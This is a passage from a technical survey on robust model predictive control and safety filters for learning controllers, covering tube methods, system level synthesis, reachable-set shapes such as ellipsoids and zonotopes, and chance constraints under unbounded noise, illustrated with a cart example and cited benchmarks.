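The tube in the last example starts as a point and widens. The linear safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger uses a tube with a constant cross-section Ω, a robust positive invariant set for the error. Its plan may start at any x_0 for which s − x_0 lies in Ω, where s is the current state, and the error then stays in Ω forever. The scheme is simple because the margins are the same at every step. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) traces the scheme to the robust MPC of Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005).

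A constant tube reserves room for errors that have not had time to build up. For the cart with K = (1, 2), the smallest Ω contains position errors of up to 0.2 and velocity errors of up to 0.4, so the plan must keep 0.6 in reserve from the first action. Choosing the starting point freely offsets part of this, but at p = 4 and v = 2 the filter certifies only [−1, −0.36], slightly less than with the widening tube.

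Computing a tube's cross-section can also take time. It took about 49 seconds in one example from *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2020), although the designer does this only once and could choose a simpler shape.

Both kinds of tube have a fixed size at each step, which is wasteful when the disturbance depends on the plan. Suppose the model itself is uncertain:

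s+ = (A + Δ_A) s + (B + Δ_B) a + w,

where Δ_A and Δ_B are unknown errors in the matrices. If the cart's motor delivers up to 10 per cent more or less force than commanded, it adds an error of up to 0.1 to the velocity at full force but none while the cart coasts. A fixed set W has to assume the larger value at all times, so the bound on the gusts rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

A homothetic tube has a cross-section of fixed shape that the optimiser can move and rescale at each step. The tube narrows where the plan uses little force and widens where it uses a lot. Elastic tubes work similarly. Rescaling would not help the cart stop before the wall, because the motor error is largest under full braking, but it would help in a corridor where the cart mostly needs small corrections. *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems* (Sieber, Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) cites earlier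 work showing that optimising the feedback during operation gives the tube more freedom than moving and rescaling a fixed shape.

### Optimising the feedback together with the plan

Letting the optimiser choose K for each situation, as the two-gain example suggests, makes the problem non-convex, because the margins contain powers of A − BK, in which the entries of K multiply one another. A solver may therefore miss the best gain or fail to find one that works.

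System level synthesis (SLS) avoids this by optimising the effects of the feedback directly. Let R_{k,j} be the matrix that gives the effect of the disturbance w_j on the state at step k, and M_{k,j} the matrix that gives the correction the controller makes for it at that step. Then

e_k = Σ_j R_{k,j} w_j

a_k = u_k + Σ_j M_{k,j} w_j,

where j runs over the disturbances that have already occurred. The controller can work out these disturbances from the states it has measured and the actions it has taken. The two sets of matrices must agree with the dynamics:

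R_{j+1,j} = I, R_{k+1,j} = A R_{k,j} + B M_{k,j}.

These equations are linear in the unknowns. The margin for limit i at step k becomes

Σ_j max (C_i R_{k,j} + D_i M_{k,j}) w over all w in W,

which is a convex function of R and M. A solver can therefore find the best plan and the best feedback together.

For the cart, M is a list of corrections to each gust. The gain (1, 2) corresponds to the list −2, +1, 0, and the gain (0.25, 1) to −1, −0.25, 0, +0.0625. The reserved acceleration is 0.2 times the sum of the corrections' absolute values, which is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the first list. SLS can use any list, including one that changes along the plan, so it also certifies the whole set [−1, −1/15] at p = 4 and v = 2. In the narrow corridor it can use the stronger corrections.

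An affine feedback policy applies a planned action plus corrections proportional to past deviations. Leeman and colleagues proved that, for linear systems with box-shaped disturbances, a plan and matrices can satisfy the tightened constraints if and only if some affine feedback policy keeps the system within its limits over the horizon. SLS is therefore exact among affine policies, but a full scenario tree can be less conservative because its response to a strong gust need not be a scaled-up version of its response to a weak one.

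### Certified regions and computing times

Leeman and colleagues built a safety filter using SLS and tested it on a system much like the cart, with position and velocity both limited to ±5 and a horizon of 10. The set of states from which the filter found a safe plan was close to the largest possible and clearly larger than the fixed-gain filter's set. The SLS filter also changed the learner's actions less in the worst case. But the comparison used only one fixed gain, from a standard design that penalises control effort heavily. Some of the advantage might disappear with a better gain, since the cart example shows that the result can depend heavily on that choice.

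The extra freedom makes the SLS filter slower to solve, at 65.7 milliseconds on average compared with 4.8 for the fixed gain. Leeman and colleagues therefore also proposed a version that optimises in advance. It finds the largest box of states from which a feedback controller can always bring the system back into the box within N steps, without breaking a limit on the way. During operation, the filter checks whether the learner's action keeps the next state in the box for every disturbance, which took 0.031 milliseconds, and otherwise runs the stored controller. However, a box is a crude shape, and this one did not even contain all of the largest invariant set under the fixed gain.

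Sieber and colleagues extended SLS to systems with uncertain matrices. In their method, the optimiser reshapes a simple disturbance set at each step so that it covers both the model errors and the external disturbances. Homothetic tubes are a special case in which the optimiser can only scale and shift the set. On a system with two state variables, their method and an earlier SLS method by Chen and co-workers certified more of the largest robust control invariant set than the other tube methods they tested, especially under large uncertainty.

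Chen's method usually certified slightly more than that of Sieber and colleagues, but its guarantee applies only to a task of fixed length, with a horizon that shrinks as the task proceeds. Sieber's method adds terminal conditions that keep the problem solvable when the controller replans over a full horizon at every step. At a horizon of 10, Sieber's method took 99.5 milliseconds on average, while the others ranged from 6.4 milliseconds to nearly two seconds, so optimising the feedback was not always the slowest option.

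Larger regions are not guaranteed either. *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* tightens the constraints differently, and its certified region was only about 4% larger by volume than that of the tube method it was compared with. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) attributes its advantage over tube MPC both to optimising the feedback during operation and to a more flexible description of the uncertainty, so the feedback may explain only part of the advantage.

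Computing time becomes a problem because the number of matrices grows with the square of the horizon. A horizon of N steps needs one correction matrix for each pair of a disturbance and a later step, or N(N − 1)/2 in all. With a horizon of 10, the cart has 90 feedback numbers to optimise, compared with 10 planned actions. A chain of ten masses, with 20 state variables and 10 forces, has 9,000 feedback numbers at the same horizon.

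Sieber and colleagues reduced the delay by splitting the computation into a slow process and a fast one. The slow process optimises the tubes and stores them in a small memory. The fast process optimises only the plan, using a weighted average of the stored tubes. It also keeps the tubes from its last solution, shifted by one step, so that it always has a workable option when the memory changes.

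In a test on a simulated vertical take-off vehicle with six state variables, side winds and errors of up to 5 per cent in two model parameters, the median time per step fell from 720 to 17 milliseconds. The slow process updated the tubes only every tenth step, and the average value of the cost function rose by about 8 per cent. That is a good trade if the vehicle must react several times a second, because the full method is too slow for that.

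Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Fast System Level Synthesis*, made the joint optimisation itself faster. Their algorithm alternates between two easier problems:

1. It fixes the margins and optimises the plan. The solution also shows which limits hold the plan back, and by how much.
2. It fixes the plan and optimises the feedback, with a heavier penalty on errors that push the system towards those limits. This is a series of standard control problems without constraints, which a short backward recursion solves one after another.
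3. It recomputes the margins from the new feedback and returns to the plan.

For the cart, this procedure would strengthen the position corrections when the wall is the tightest limit and weaken them when the brakes are. On the chains of masses, the algorithm was up to 1,000 times faster than two commercial solvers and usually needed only a few rounds. Each round takes time proportional to N², or to N if enough processors work in parallel.

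Every round also produces a plan that satisfies the tightened constraints, so the controller can stop early and still be safe. The proof that the rounds converge to the best solution assumes small disturbances and a starting point close to that solution. The algorithm also assumes that the disturbances lie in a ball or ellipsoid, and Leeman and colleagues leave polytopes to future work.

### Tubes for nonlinear systems

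With nonlinear dynamics, the error equation depends on the plan. The same gust can have a larger effect in some parts of the state space than in others, so the designer can't compute one set of margins for all plans.

The simplest remedy is to keep a linear model and treat its errors as part of the disturbance, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* does. This makes W larger. All the linear results then apply, as long as W contains the model's error for every state and action that the system may use. The method works well for mild nonlinearities, but a strongly nonlinear system may need a W so large that no plan satisfies the tightened constraints.

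A less cautious method linearises the dynamics around the plan itself. The matrices A_k and B_k then change along the plan, and a remainder r_k accounts for what the linearisation leaves out:

e_{k+1} = A_k e_k + B_k m_k + r_k + w_k,

where m_k is the correction. If the dynamics are smooth, the remainder is at most proportional to the square of the deviation. It is therefore very small in a narrow tube but grows quickly as the tube widens, and a larger remainder widens the tube further.

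A system with one variable shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose the feedback halves the error at every step, the remainder is at most the square of the error, and the disturbance is at most b. If τ_k bounds the error at step k, then

τ_{k+1} = 0.5τ_k + τ_k² + b.

For b = 0.05, the nonlinear bound settles at about 0.14, compared with 0.1 for the linear system. For b = 0.07, the linear system would settle at 0.14, but the nonlinear bound grows without limit, as it does for any b above 0.0625. The tube then gives no long-run guarantee, although the real remainder may be smaller than its bound and the system may be stable.

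*Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis* (2023) optimises the plan, the feedback and the bounds on the remainder together. The optimiser can steer the plan through regions where the dynamics are less curved, or use more control effort to keep the tube narrow. In a simulation of a rotating rigid body, the method was less conservative than both a nonlinear method without feedback and existing linear methods that also optimise the feedback.

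The joint problem is no longer convex. *Fast System Level Synthesis* proposes solving it through a sequence of convex approximations. Each has the same structure as the linear problem, so the fast algorithm can solve it. The designer must still supply a bound on the curvature of the dynamics, and an underestimate would make the tube too narrow.

Most robust MPC methods save time by computing the feedback or the reachable sets in advance and optimising only the plan during operation, according to *Joint Synthesis of Trajectory and Controlled Invariant Funnel for Discrete-time Systems* (2022). In some methods, the designer fixes the feedback and the shape of the tube in advance, and the optimiser adjusts only the tube's size during operation. Nonlinear tube MPC can become either too conservative or too demanding to compute, according to *Safe-by-Design Planner-Tracker Synthesis* (2022). For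 a system that has to react quickly, a fixed gain chosen for the task may therefore be more useful than a feedback law that the computer can't optimise in time.

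## How are reachable sets stored and computed as ellipsoids and polytopes?

For a linear system with fixed feedback, tube methods can compute their margins without storing the error sets at all. With nonlinear dynamics, the error at each step depends on how large the set already is, so the computer has to keep a description of the set and update it. Most methods repeat the same two operations:

X_{k+1} = M X_k ⊕ W.

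The linear map M turns and stretches the reachable set, and the Minkowski sum then enlarges it by the disturbance set W. A type of shape is convenient if both operations produce a shape of the same type. If they don't, the computer has to enclose the result in a larger set of that type. This outer approximation preserves the safety guarantee but can rule out safe actions.

### Boxes and the wrapping effect

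A box gives a lower and an upper limit for each state variable, so it needs only 2n numbers for n variables. The sum of two boxes is also a box, found by adding their limits. But a linear map usually turns a box into a tilted shape, which must then be enclosed in a larger box.

Suppose the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice its area. Rotating that box and enclosing it again doubles the area again, so after ten steps the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set, which is still a square of the original size. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) describes this growth, known as the wrapping effect, as a weakness of boxes.

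The wrapping effect can make a stable system look unstable. With the strong feedback gain K = (1, 2), the cart's position error never exceeds 0.2. Two steps ahead, a position error of 0.2 can occur only with a velocity error between −0.4 and 0. The smallest box around the possible errors also includes a position error of 0.2 combined with a velocity error of +0.4, which would give a position error of 0.6 at the next step. With boxes, the computed bound on the position error grows from 0.2 to 0.6, 1.4 and 3.0, and continues to grow after that.

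Without feedback, boxes don't loosen the cart's position bounds. The map then has no negative entries, so the largest position and velocity errors occur together and the box gives the exact margins. With full braking as the backup policy, the box is enough to certify the whole safe action set [−1, −1/15] at p = 4 and v = 2.

### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid has a centre c and a symmetric, positive definite matrix Q:

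E(c, Q) = { s : (s − c)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (s − c) ≤ 1 }.

The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the square roots of Q's eigenvalues. Storing the ellipsoid takes n(n + 3)/2 numbers for a system with n state variables, which is 5 for the cart and 230 for a system with 20 state variables. The storage needed doesn't increase with the number of steps.

A linear map of an ellipsoid is exact, since M E(c, Q) = E(Mc, MQMᵀ) for an invertible M. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, but for every β > 0

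E(c1, Q1) ⊕ E(c2, Q2) ⊆ E(c1 + c2, (1 + 1/β)Q1 + (1 + β)Q2).

To see why, compare how far the two sides extend from their centres in a direction d. Write q1 = dᵀQ1d and q2 = dᵀQ2d. The true sum extends √q1 + √q2, whose square is q1 + q2 + 2√(q1q2). The square of the bound is q1 + q2 + q1/β + βq2. The difference between the squares is

(√(q1/β) − √(βq2))²,

which is never negative. It is zero where β = √(q1/q2), so the bound is exact in those directions and too large elsewhere. If the two ellipsoids have the same shape and orientation, a single β makes the bound exact everywhere.

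A common choice is β = √(Tr Q1 / Tr Q2), where the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This gives, without any search, the bound with the smallest trace, which equals the sum of its squared half-axes.

Two perpendicular segments, each running from −1 to 1, are ellipsoids with no width. Their matrices, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), have no inverse, but the sum formula still works. It gives β = 1 and a bound with Q = diag(2, 2), which is a disc of radius √2 and area 6.28. The true sum is a square of area 4, so the disc is 57 per cent too large. Further turns leave the disc unchanged, whereas the boxes around the square kept doubling.

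Ellipsoids also work better than boxes for the cart with strong feedback. The table shows the bound on the position error, computed by applying the trace rule at every step.

| Steps ahead | True error | Ellipsoids | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 3.0 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.45 | none |

The ellipsoids settle at more than twice the true error with feedback, but they overestimate it less without feedback. In that case, their position margin at the critical fourth step is 1.29 instead of 1.2, which shrinks the certified set at p = 4 and v = 2 from [−1, −0.067] to [−1, −0.098].

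Checking an ellipsoid against a linear limit dᵀs ≤ b takes one formula:

dᵀc + √(dᵀQd) ≤ b.

An optimiser can differentiate this expression, which makes ellipsoids practical inside a planning problem.

### Planning with a learned model

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, used ellipsoids to plan with a partly learned model. The designer knows part of the dynamics and learns the rest from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ for each state and action. The method assumes that, with high probability, the true value lies within κ standard deviations of the prediction.

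Given an ellipsoid of possible states and a planned action, the method computes the next ellipsoid in three steps.

1. It linearises the known model at the centre and maps the ellipsoid exactly. The learned prediction shifts the centre.
2. It bounds everything this leaves out. In each coordinate the error is at most κσ + L₁l²/2 + L₂l, where l is the largest distance from the centre to any state in the ellipsoid. L₁ limits how fast the slope of the known model can change, and L₂ limits how fast the unknown part can change.
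3. These errors form a box. The method encloses the box in an ellipsoid and adds it using the sum bound.

A box with half-widths b_1, …, b_n fits inside the ellipsoid with Q = n·diag(b_1², …, b_n²). The paper gives Q = √n·diag(b_1, …, b_n), presumably a misprint. The ellipsoid with this second Q contains the box only if the half-widths add up to at most √n, so whether it is safe to use would depend on the units of measurement.

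The SafeMPC algorithm looks for a plan whose ellipsoids all stay within the limits and whose last ellipsoid lies in a safe polytope, where a known controller can take over. The plan includes fixed feedback, as in tube MPC. If the solver finds no plan, SafeMPC continues with the previous plan, as in the predictive filters of Wabersich and Zeilinger.

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The known model underestimated the pendulum's mass and omitted friction, and the learner started with 25 measurements. It then repeatedly chose the state and action whose outcome was most uncertain, provided it could plan a way back to the safe polytope.

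With a one-step horizon, the learner could explore only just outside the polytope and soon stopped gaining much information. A four-step horizon worked best. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the polytope, which slowed exploration at first. Approximation errors build up over the horizon, so a longer one doesn't always certify more actions, although it would with exact sets.

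The extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), adds a second way to compute the ellipsoids. This method linearises the learned prediction as well as the known model, so the remaining error can be smaller. The constants it needs describe only known functions, so the designer doesn't have to guess how fast the unknown part can change.

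This version also plans two trajectories at once, a short one that returns to safety and a longer one that pursues the task. They must share at least the first action. Koller and colleagues use a small example to explain why they plan both together. An agent at 0 can move by −1, 0 or +1, and negative positions are forbidden. Position −1 would bring the largest reward and +1 a smaller one. If a filter replaces the preferred action −1 with the nearest safe action, the agent stays at 0 forever, although it could safely move to +1.

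They then simulated a cart that had to balance a pole while driving to a target just short of the end of its rail. They ran each setting 48 times, in six repetitions of eight learning episodes. The comparison method, cautious MPC, used approximate probabilistic constraints and had no plan for returning to safety.

| Task horizon | Failures, cautious MPC | Failures, SafeMPC | Final cost, cautious MPC | Final cost, SafeMPC |
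|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With the longest horizon, ensuring safety reduced performance by only about 7 per cent, although the performance figures exclude failed runs. With shorter horizons, SafeMPC stayed safe but did the task badly.

These experiments don't test the full guarantee. Koller and colleagues set κ to 2 because the theoretical value can be very conservative, and they used the true dynamics to design the safe polytope or the backup controller. Even 48 independent runs without a failure would fit a failure rate of several per cent.

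### Polytopes

A polytope has two common descriptions. The facet description is a list of inequalities d_iᵀs ≤ b_i, one for each flat side. The vertex description lists the corners, and the polytope consists of all their weighted averages. One description can be much longer than the other. A 20-dimensional box has 40 facets but 1,048,576 vertices, and these counts are swapped for the 20-dimensional version of an octahedron.

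If a polytope is stored as vertices, the computer can apply a linear map M exactly and easily by mapping each one. If it is stored as facets, the calculation is easy when M has an inverse, since d_iᵀM⁻¹ replaces d_iᵀ. The cart's map under the strong gain has no inverse, so the computer would have to work out the facets of a flattened shape, which is much harder in high dimensions.

Sums are the main difficulty with polytopes. If the polytopes are stored as vertices, the computer adds every vertex of one to every vertex of the other and discards the points that aren't vertices of the result. If they are stored as facets, it has to find new facets that neither polytope had. This is manageable in two dimensions, because the sum of two polygons has at most as many sides as the two polygons combined. The cart's error set therefore gains at most two sides per step.

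The number of facets can grow quickly in higher dimensions. The sum of l segments in n dimensions can have up to 2·C(l, n − 1) facets, where C(l, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the segments. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) gives half this number, which counts each pair of parallel facets once. With six state variables, 20 segments can produce 31,008 facets, and 40 segments can produce more than 1.3 million.

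Checking whether a polytope respects the limits is much easier. For each limit dᵀs ≤ b, the computer maximises dᵀs over the reachable polytope and compares the result with b. This takes one linear program per limit if the polytope is described by its facets. If it is described by its vertices, the computer only has to evaluate dᵀs at each vertex. The test is hard in general when the reachable set is described by facets and the target set by vertices.

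Polytopes therefore suit sets that stay fixed, such as the limits and the terminal set. Koller and colleagues use polytopes for these sets and ellipsoids for the sets that change at every step.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a polytope that is the sum of a centre and several segments, called generators:

Z = { c + α_1g_1 + … + α_pg_p : each α_i between −1 and 1 }.

Two generators in a plane make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon, unless some are parallel. The computer stores only the center c and the generators, so it doesn't have to list facets or vertices.

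Both operations are exact. A linear map multiplies the centre and each generator by M. A sum adds the centres and puts the two lists of generators together. Checking a limit is just as simple, because the zonotope respects dᵀs ≤ b exactly when

dᵀc + |dᵀg_1| + … + |dᵀg_p| ≤ b.

Without feedback, the cart's error set after k steps has the generators (0, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2) and so on, one for each gust. Their first entries add up to 0.1k(k − 1), which is the exact position margin from the tube calculation.

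The drawback is that every step adds generators, n of them if W is a box in n dimensions. *Under-Approximate Reachability Analysis for a Class of Linear Systems with Inputs* (2021) gives the memory needed to store all the sets up to step N as on the order of N²n² numbers. Generators still take far less memory than facets. With 20 state variables, the set after 100 steps has 2,000 generators, or 40,000 numbers, while a facet description could need more than 10⁴⁵ inequalities.

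Zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, so they can't represent a triangle. The intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, which matters if a computation has to cut a set at a limit. Constrained zonotopes also require the α_i to satisfy linear equations. They can represent any bounded polytope and are closed under intersection, as *Ellipsotopes* (2021) notes, but checking a limit then requires solving a linear program instead of evaluating a simple formula.

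### Reducing the number of generators

For long horizons, the computer can replace a zonotope with a larger one that contains it and has fewer generators. This is called order reduction, and the order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. The "boxing" method keeps some generators, usually the longest, and encloses the rest in a box. The box's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the discarded generators' entries in that coordinate. The "absorption" method stretches n of the kept generators until they cover the discarded ones.

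Boxing at every step can bring back the wrapping effect. Suppose the next map rotates the set by 45 degrees. Boxing the generator (1, 0) first doesn't enlarge the set, because the generator already lies along an axis. The generator (1, 1) would rotate to (0, 1.41), but if the computer boxes it first, the rotated result extends 1.41 along both axes.

Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, estimate this loss one step ahead for each generator and use the estimate to choose between boxing and absorption. In almost all of the eleven nonlinear scenarios they tested, the method produced tighter final sets than any of four standard methods, and it took about 10 per cent more computing time on average than the best of the four. It did worse on two families of benchmarks, which they attribute to poor predictions of the next map.

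The earlier *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) found much less difference between reduction methods. The seven it tested gave similar errors in volume, and the shape of the sets mattered more than the method. But it compared single reductions, while Krsmanović and colleagues measured the set at the end of a whole run. Small differences can build up over hundreds of reductions, so the choice of method probably matters most for long horizons.

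Another option is to skip building the whole set and compute only how far the sum extends in particular directions, as *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) sometimes does. This is enough if the limits are linear and the designer knows them in advance.

### Curved sets for nonlinear systems

The usual way to extend zonotopes to nonlinear dynamics is to linearise around a point in the set, map the zonotope, add a box that bounds the linearisation error, reduce the order, and repeat at the next step. The linearisation error grows with the size of the set, as it does for nonlinear tubes.

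Linearisation also hides how the result depends on the action, which is a problem when the aim is to find the safe actions. In the example of the machine with the fan, z+ = z + 1 − 4a², the limit is 10 and the current temperature is 10. To test all actions from −1 to 1 together, the computer linearises around a = 0. The slope there is zero, so the error term contains the fan's whole effect and lies between −4 and 0. The computed range is 7 to 11 for every action, so the test certifies none of them, although half are safe.

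A polynomial zonotope keeps the curved term. It has the form

c + Σ_i (product of powers of α_1, …, α_p) g_i + Σ_j η_j v_j,

where every α and η lies between −1 and 1. The same α can appear in several terms, so the set can be non-convex. For the fan, the action is a = α and the next temperature is 11 − 4α². The limit then requires α² ≥ 1/4, which gives the exact safe set [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1].

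The η_j represent disturbances and approximation errors, which the controller can't choose, so the limit must hold for all their values. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on the temperature, the condition becomes 11 − 4α² + 0.1 ≤ 10, and the fan must run at a speed of at least 0.524 in either direction.

Linear maps of polynomial zonotopes and their sums with zonotopes remain exact. Kochdumper and Althoff made the representation practical by storing only the products of factors that occur. An earlier version stored every product up to a chosen degree, which requires 30,045,015 generators for 20 factors and degree 10. In the sparse version, the computing time of every operation grows at most polynomially with the number of state variables.

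### Correcting a learner's actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski et al., 2022) uses this idea in a safety filter. The filter computes one reachable set for all permitted actions over a short horizon, including the times between steps. Wherever this set meets an obstacle, the filter derives a polynomial condition on the α that describe the action. If the learner's action violates any of these conditions, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies them all.

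The obstacles are polytopes, and a state avoids an obstacle if it lies outside at least one facet. The optimiser therefore has to choose a facet for each possible collision, such as whether to pass on the left or right. This choice makes the optimisation a mixed-integer problem, which can be very slow to solve. The filter can save time by enclosing the curved sets in ordinary zonotopes, which simplifies the conditions but rules out some safe actions.

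Kochdumper and colleagues tested the filter on four systems.

| System | State variables / action variables | Horizon | Average optimisation time | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model racing car (real) | 5 / 2 | 2 s | 0.14 s | Avoided an obstacle that the car hit without the filter |
| Car in traffic (simulated) | 4 / 2 | 0.8 s | 0.043 s | No collisions in 2,000 scenarios, compared with 10 without the filter |
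| Quadrotor in a vertical plane (simulated) | 6 / 2 | 0.5 s | 0.004 s | No violations during training |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions (simulated) | 10 / 3 | 3 s | not reported | Intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps |

With the filter, the car reached its goal in 96.25 per cent of traffic scenarios, up slightly from 95.35 per cent, so the filter didn't make it drive too cautiously to get there. Correcting the planar quadrotor's actions was fast because its safe set was convex, so the optimiser didn't have to choose between facets.

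The three-dimensional quadrotor had to fly through tunnels full of obstacles, and the new filter changed its action in 88 per cent of the steps, so the filter determined much of the flight. An earlier reachability filter intervened equally often, with an average correction of 1.22 metres per second. The new filter's average was 1.13, a modest improvement of 7 per cent.

The designer can do most of the work on reachable sets in advance, and the optimisation times do not include it. That work grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables. The designer also has to divide the possible starting states into small regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The planar quadrotor needs 256. Symmetry reduces the number of regions. For example, a car responds in the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so the designer does not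 have to divide up its position or heading.

The basic filter guarantees safety only up to its horizon. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end at a standstill, which would serve as a terminal set. In traffic, the guarantee also assumes that other drivers obey the rules. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) says that this and similar work did not prove that the filtered policy performs as well as the best safe policy.

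### Choosing a shape

For a linear system with bounded disturbances, zonotopes are usually the best default because linear maps and Minkowski sums can be computed exactly and memory use grows slowly. Ellipsoids are more attractive when an optimiser has to recompute the sets many times per step, or when the uncertainty comes from a Gaussian model, whose confidence regions are ellipsoids. *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes ellipsotopes as unifying ellipsoids and constrained zonotopes. They can represent both bounded and Gaussian uncertainty in the same system, but need a more complicated description.

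| Shape | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Storage in n dimensions | Growth with each step | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Usually approximate | Exact | 2n numbers | None | Quick bounds, maps without negative entries |
| Ellipsoid | Exact | Approximate | n(n + 3)/2 numbers | None | Repeated planning, Gaussian models |
| Polytope, by facets | Exact, easy if M has an inverse | Exact but expensive | n + 1 numbers per facet | Can be very fast | Limits and terminal sets |
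| Polytope, by vertices | Exact | Exact but expensive | n numbers per vertex | Can be very fast | Two or three dimensions |
| Zonotope | Exact | Exact | n numbers per generator, plus the centre | One batch of generators, unless reduced | Linear systems, many dimensions |
| Polynomial zonotope | Exact | Exact | n numbers per generator, plus the centre and exponents | New generators, unless reduced | Nonlinear systems, testing many actions at once |

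## What if the range of disturbances is unknown or unbounded?

Reachable sets are only as reliable as the disturbance set W used to compute them, whatever shape they are stored as. The calculations so far used a known W, with gusts on the cart between −0.2 and 0.2. Real gusts have no guaranteed maximum, and a designer often knows them only from measurements.

### Gaussian noise leaves no safe action

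Gusts that follow a Gaussian distribution can be arbitrarily large, so no state of the cart is safe with probability one and S(s) is always empty. If Gaussian noise acts on every state variable, the one-step support is the whole state space, so S(s) is also empty under any constraint that bounds the state.

Accepting a probability of safety below one doesn't always help if the guarantee has to last forever. If the cart is in a corridor with a wall at each end, it has at least some fixed probability ε of leaving the corridor within the next two steps, whatever the controller does. Its chance of still being inside after 2m steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. With only one wall, the cart can keep backing away, making a collision less and less likely, so it has a chance of staying safe forever.

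### Cutting off the tails

The simplest remedy is to ignore gusts beyond some size. Let the standard deviation of the gusts be 1/15, so that the earlier limit of 0.2 is three standard deviations. The table shows how the choice of cut-off affects the cart at p = 4 and v = 2.

| Cut-off (standard deviations) | Largest gust in W | Average wait for a gust outside W | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 370 steps | [−1, −0.07] |
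| 4 | 0.27 | 16,000 steps | [−1, −0.20] |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.7 million steps | [−1, −0.33] |
| 6 | 0.40 | 500 million steps | [−1, −0.50] |

At ten steps per second, the disturbance exceeds a cut-off of three standard deviations about every 37 seconds, and a cut-off of six about every year and a half. These figures assume Gaussian tails, which are hard to check that far out. A gust outside W doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but the proof no longer covers what happens next.

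In a simulation, the designer can guarantee a bound on the noise by restricting the draws. Gros and Zanon did this to keep their noise within a radius of 0.005. They give the covariance of the normal noise as 1/300, presumably meaning the standard deviation, in which case about a third of unrestricted draws would have landed outside that radius. A result obtained this way is weak evidence about a machine with real Gaussian noise.

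### Accepting a small risk

A chance constraint requires only that the limits hold with some probability α over a finite horizon:

P[ h(s_k, a_k) ≤ 0 for all k from 0 to N ] ≥ α.

This can allow many more actions than a cut-off. If the cart takes action a and then brakes fully, its position four steps ahead is

9 + 3a + 3w_0 + 2w_1 + w_2,

where w_0, w_1 and w_2 are the first three gusts. With independent Gaussian gusts, the standard deviation of this position is √14/15, or about 0.25. Nearly all the risk comes from this step, so the cart stays below 10 with probability 99.9 per cent for any a up to about 0.07. The cut-off at three standard deviations excluded even coasting, because it allowed for three extreme gusts in a row.

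The risk accumulates over time, however. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires reducing the risk per step to about one in 100,000.

The total risk over a trajectory is never more than the sum of the risks at each step, even when the steps are dependent, as they usually are. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) suggests this rule, called the union bound, as one way to combine guarantees for each time step into a guarantee for the whole trajectory, because it holds however the prediction errors at different steps are correlated. The bound is loose when the errors tend to occur together.

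Replanning adds to the problem because a plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success may lead to a state where no plan has such a good chance. Even if the controller always finds one, each new plan adds a risk of up to 0.1 per cent, so after 1,000 plans the union bound on the total risk reaches 100 per cent and gives no guarantee. With the exact S(s), the controller can choose any safe action at every step without weakening the guarantee.

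Wabersich and Zeilinger nevertheless require their nonlinear filter to respect the limits at all times with a chosen probability. They can do so because their system is deterministic and its unknown parameters never change. If the model's error bounds hold for the true parameters, they hold at every step, so the risk does not accumulate over time. A system disturbed by a new random gust at each step would need a different argument.

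### The probability of staying safe forever

When the noise distribution is known, the designer can compute how likely the system is to stay safe from each state. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) defines K_α as the set of states from which some policy keeps the system within its limits forever with probability at least α. K_1 is the set of safe states in the strict sense.

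Omidi and colleagues compute these sets by giving the controller a reward of 1 for each step within the limits and 0 otherwise, and by treating any state outside the limits as one the system can't leave. The long-run average reward is then 1 for a run that never fails and 0 for a run that fails, because a failed run earns nothing more. The expected average reward is therefore the probability of never failing. They prove that, for finitely many states and actions, a state belongs to K_α exactly when its best achievable expected average reward is at least α.

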